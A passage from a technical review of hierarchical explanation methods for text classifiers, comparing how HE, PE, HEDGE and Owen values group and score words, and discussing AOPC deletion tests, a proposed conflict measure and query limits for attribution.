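Restricting groups to continuous spans probably matters more for natural language inference than for short reviews. Singhvi and colleagues found that interactions in GPT-2 and BERT weaken with distance, so in a short review, many of the important groups are likely to be continuous. In natural language inference, the classifier has to compare two sentences. Ju and colleagues give an example in which "has a" in one sentence corresponds to "available" in the other, and no short span contains both.

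With removal scores, HE's search runs the classifier about 3n² times for a sentence of n words, or 1,200 times for twenty words. Storing outputs for reuse roughly halves this. *PE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) also allows groups of separated words but is designed to search faster. It trains two projections that place words in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry suited to tree structures. One projection represents the words' relation to the labels and the other their grammatical roles. PE combines distances in these spaces with removal scores, then joins groups much like a standard algorithm for finding the shortest connecting tree. On Yelp reviews, it took 2.2 seconds per text, compared with 16 to 20 for two versions of HE and 70 for HEDGE.

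PE's removal term measures how important a pair is, not how strongly its members interact. Without the distances, PE would first merge "not" and "very" in the running example, even though these words have no interaction of their own. Removing both lowers the score for "negative" by 3.4, whereas removing "not" and "good" lowers it by only 1.4. Whether the distances correct such choices depends on the trained projections and on how much weight the analyst gives them.

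### How the grouping affects the scores

The choice of group also determines how much the choice of scoring method matters. This table uses the label "positive" again:

| Pair | Who chooses it | Isolation | Removal | One-player |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| very good | parse tree | +3 | −0.9 | +1.05 |
| not very | HEDGE | −0.5 | −3.4 | −1.95 |
| not … good | HE | −1.5 | −1.4 | −1.45 |

The scores differ because of the pair's interactions with the remaining word, which total −3.9 for "very good" but only +0.1 for "not" with "good". With "not" and "good" grouped, an analyst could report any of the three scores without misleading the reader. The total is small here because the emphasis of +1 nearly cancels the three-word interaction of −0.9, which won't always happen in other texts. But keeping strongly interacting words together generally makes the choice of score matter less.

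HEDGE's criterion supports this grouping, and HEDGE misses it only because of the connecting rule. If HEDGE could cut a word out of the middle of a span, separating "very" from "not" and "good" would break interactions totalling −0.1 for the label "negative", far below the 2.9 and 3.9 for the cuts it can make.

The scoring methods agree when a display always treats "not" and "good" as one unit, but such a display can't show that masking "not" changes the label. Readers need the word-level scores to see that reversal, and the methods disagree again at that level.

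### Word scores that respect a hierarchy

Once an analyst has chosen the groups, the Owen value can make the scores of the words in each group sum to the group's score. It is a Shapley value restricted to orders in which a group's words enter consecutively. In "not very good", grouping "very" and "good" leaves four of the six orders, since "not" can't enter between them.

| Grouping | not | very | good | Score of the pair |
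| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No groups (Shapley) | −2.3 | +0.2 | +0.7 | |
| "very good" | −2.45 | +0.275 | +0.775 | +1.05 |
| "not very" | −2.225 | +0.275 | +0.55 | −1.95 |

In both groupings, the words' scores sum exactly to the pair's one-player score, and the scores of all the units sum to −1.4. Attributions at different levels of the chosen hierarchy therefore don't conflict, but a word's score can depend on which hierarchy we choose. For the same text and classifier, "good" scores +0.775 if we group it with "very" and +0.55 if we leave it on its own.

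*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) extends Owen values to hierarchies with several levels, but applies them to images. *SCAR* (2025) uses Owen values to divide a reward among the parts of a language model's output, so that training can reinforce the parts that contributed to it. These parts can be set to tokens, phrases from a parse tree or whole sentences, with smaller parts giving more detail but requiring more computation.

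*TokenShapley* (2025) traces a language model's answer back to the context it was given, using the simpler method of summing token scores over both the answer and the context. Summing over answer tokens is exact, because the Shapley value of a sum of outputs is the sum of their Shapley values. Summing over the tokens in a context sentence gives a score that can differ from the one the sentence would get as a single player.

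### What deletion tests measure

Most comparisons of these methods use deletion tests, scored by the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. This is the average fall in the predicted label's probability over N texts after removing the k% of words ranked highest:

$$\text{AOPC}(k)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[p(\hat y\mid x_i)-p(\hat y\mid \tilde x_i^{(k)})\bigr]$$

Here x̃ is the text without those words. Delaunay's comprehensiveness measure is almost the same.

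Ju and colleagues tested BERT-base on the SST-2 development set and on 1,000 examples from MNLI, a natural language inference dataset. They removed 10% or 20% of the text, either by deleting words or by replacing them with padding. The table gives the fall in percentage points for two of the eight combinations and the average over all eight.

| Method | SST-2, 20% padded | MNLI, 20% deleted | Average |
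| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACD | 38.3 | 61.1 | 47.9 |
| Single-word removal | 43.3 | 68.2 | 52.5 |
| HEDGE | 46.7 | 70.9 | 54.7 |
| LIME | 46.8 | 75.3 | 56.2 |
| HE | 60.6 | 74.8 | 62.8 |

HE has the highest average, mostly because of a large lead on SST-2. LIME, which scores only single words, beats both older hierarchical methods and slightly outperforms HE in one combination. Ju and colleagues built versions of HE on both removal scores and LIME, and it is unclear from the table which one produced the 62.8. These figures come from the 2022 preprint. The method later appeared in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection* (2023).

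Part of HE's advantage may come from how it handles redundant words. If a review contains both "boring" and "disappointing", each has a removal score of 0 and would rank low. Hiding one changes the score of the other, so HE merges them and gives the pair its full effect. Both words then rank high, and removing both lowers the probability. A version of HE that could merge only adjacent groups did worse than the unrestricted version on both datasets, but better than the word-level explanations. Merging at random helped slightly on SST-2 and did not help on MNLI.

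The methods rank differently in different studies. Chen, Li and colleagues reran several of them with BERT on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, the source of the SST sentences. When they deleted words, HEDGE averaged 0.111, HE with LIME averaged 0.135, HE with removal scores averaged 0.090, and PE averaged 0.328. With 20% of words padded, HEDGE scored 0.194 (19.4 points), less than half the 46.7 points that Ju and colleagues measured on SST-2. PE's lead is also hard to explain, since its word scores rely mainly on single-word removal, which did not perform exceptionally well in the other studies.

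AOPC tests the order in which an explanation ranks words. When we remove the top-ranked word from "not very good", every explanation that ranks "not" first gets the same result, a fall of about 75 percentage points in the probability of "negative". The result is the same whether the explanation gives "very good" a score of +3, +0.9 or −0.9.

The published tests also make little use of the hierarchies. Chen and colleagues ranked words by their scores at the bottom level of HEDGE, so their AOPC results tested isolation scores for single words. PE likewise ranks words with a formula that doesn't use its tree. Ju and colleagues used HE's groups but divided each group's score equally among its words, which discards any difference between the group's score and the scores its words had separately.

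Chen and colleagues introduced the cohesion score, which does evaluate phrases. They move the words of the highest-scoring span to random positions in the sentence and measure how far the probability of the predicted label falls. On SST, it fell by 0.124 for BERT and 0.020 for an LSTM, compared with 0.015 for an LSTM when ACD chose the span. This tests whether the classifier needs the words in their original arrangement. But scattering any phrase damages the sentence, so the result would be more informative if compared with the fall for random spans of the same length.

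### A direct test of agreement

A test of whether phrase scores agree with word scores would have to compare the two. For a set of phrases taken from a hierarchy, it could measure the size of the conflicts relative to the size of the phrase scores:

$$\text{conflict}=\frac{\sum_S\bigl|\phi([S])-\sum_{i\in S}\phi(i)\bigr|}{\sum_S\bigl|\phi([S])\bigr|}$$

For "very good" alone, this is 0.15/1.05, or 14%. The test should also count how often the phrase score and the summed score have opposite signs. It should record how much the score of each other unit changes when the phrase merges, since larger changes can cancel and leave a small total.

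Longer phrases tend to have larger conflicts, so the analyst should compare them with random groups of the same number of words from the same sentences. Sampling error can also make the two scores differ, so the analyst should estimate both several times and check that the conflict exceeds the variation between runs.

A low conflict doesn't show that a method has found the right groups, since all three pairs in "not very good" have the same difference of 0.15. Checking the groups requires a measure of whether the words act as a unit, such as Zheng and colleagues' Q. A high conflict means that readers will draw different conclusions from the word display and the phrase display. It isn't an error, but the analyst may need both displays.

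### Finer units with a fixed number of queries

Group size also affects whether we can estimate the scores at all. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, analyse methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP as communication over a noisy channel. Each masked text is a query, and the classifier's output carries a limited amount of information about which units matter. If k of the d units matter and every combination is equally likely, identifying them from T queries requires

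$$\log_2\binom{d}{k}\le T\,C$$

where C is the most information, in bits, that one query can supply. Karakaya and Ercetin prove that if the required information per query exceeds C, the probability of error approaches 1 as the problem grows, whatever method the analyst uses. For a fixed number of queries, there is therefore a limit to how finely we can divide the input.

Suppose three of the twenty words in a review matter. There are 1,140 ways to choose three words, so identifying them takes about 10 bits. If a tokenizer divides the review into thirty tokens and the three words into five, there are 142,506 combinations, and identifying the five tokens takes about 17 bits. If each query can return the same amount of information in both cases, the minimum number of queries rises by about 70%. If the analyst wants a precise score for every unit rather than a list of the important ones, the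 minimum grows at least in proportion to the number of units.

This calculation treats the tokens as unrelated. An analyst who knows that the pieces of a word matter together would still need only 10 bits, and scoring whole words in effect achieves this. Scoring phrases reduces the number of bits further if the classifier uses those phrases as units. But searching for the phrases also takes queries, while using a parse tree takes none.

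Karakaya and Ercetin experimented on simulated data and one photograph. For the photograph, an artificial model added up the brightness of a face and some random noise. With 300 queries, their estimates identified the face when the picture was divided into well under 150 segments, but failed as the number of segments approached 300. The regression then had nearly as many unknown scores as queries, which could explain the failure even if channel capacity played no part. In a separate test using a regression that favours setting most scores to zero, quality fell at about the point where the required information exceeded their estimate of what the queries supplied.

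They also found that strong interactions prevented reliable recovery even without random noise, because separate scores can't represent them. For "not very good", estimating the classifier's output on masked text from the three words' Shapley values gives errors of up to 2.1. Merging "very" and "good" lowers the largest error only to 1.95, while merging "not" and "good" lowers it to 0.05, although merging also leaves fewer masked texts to explain. Grouping words therefore helps most when the words that interact most strongly are in the same group.

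Karakaya and Ercetin discuss tokenization only as an analogy and leave experiments on text for future work. In Delaunay's audit, scoring subwords instead of words barely changed comprehensiveness under deletion, which gives some reason to expect that tokenization has a small effect in practice. But comprehensiveness depends only on finding the most important words, and accurate scores for every token could require many more queries.
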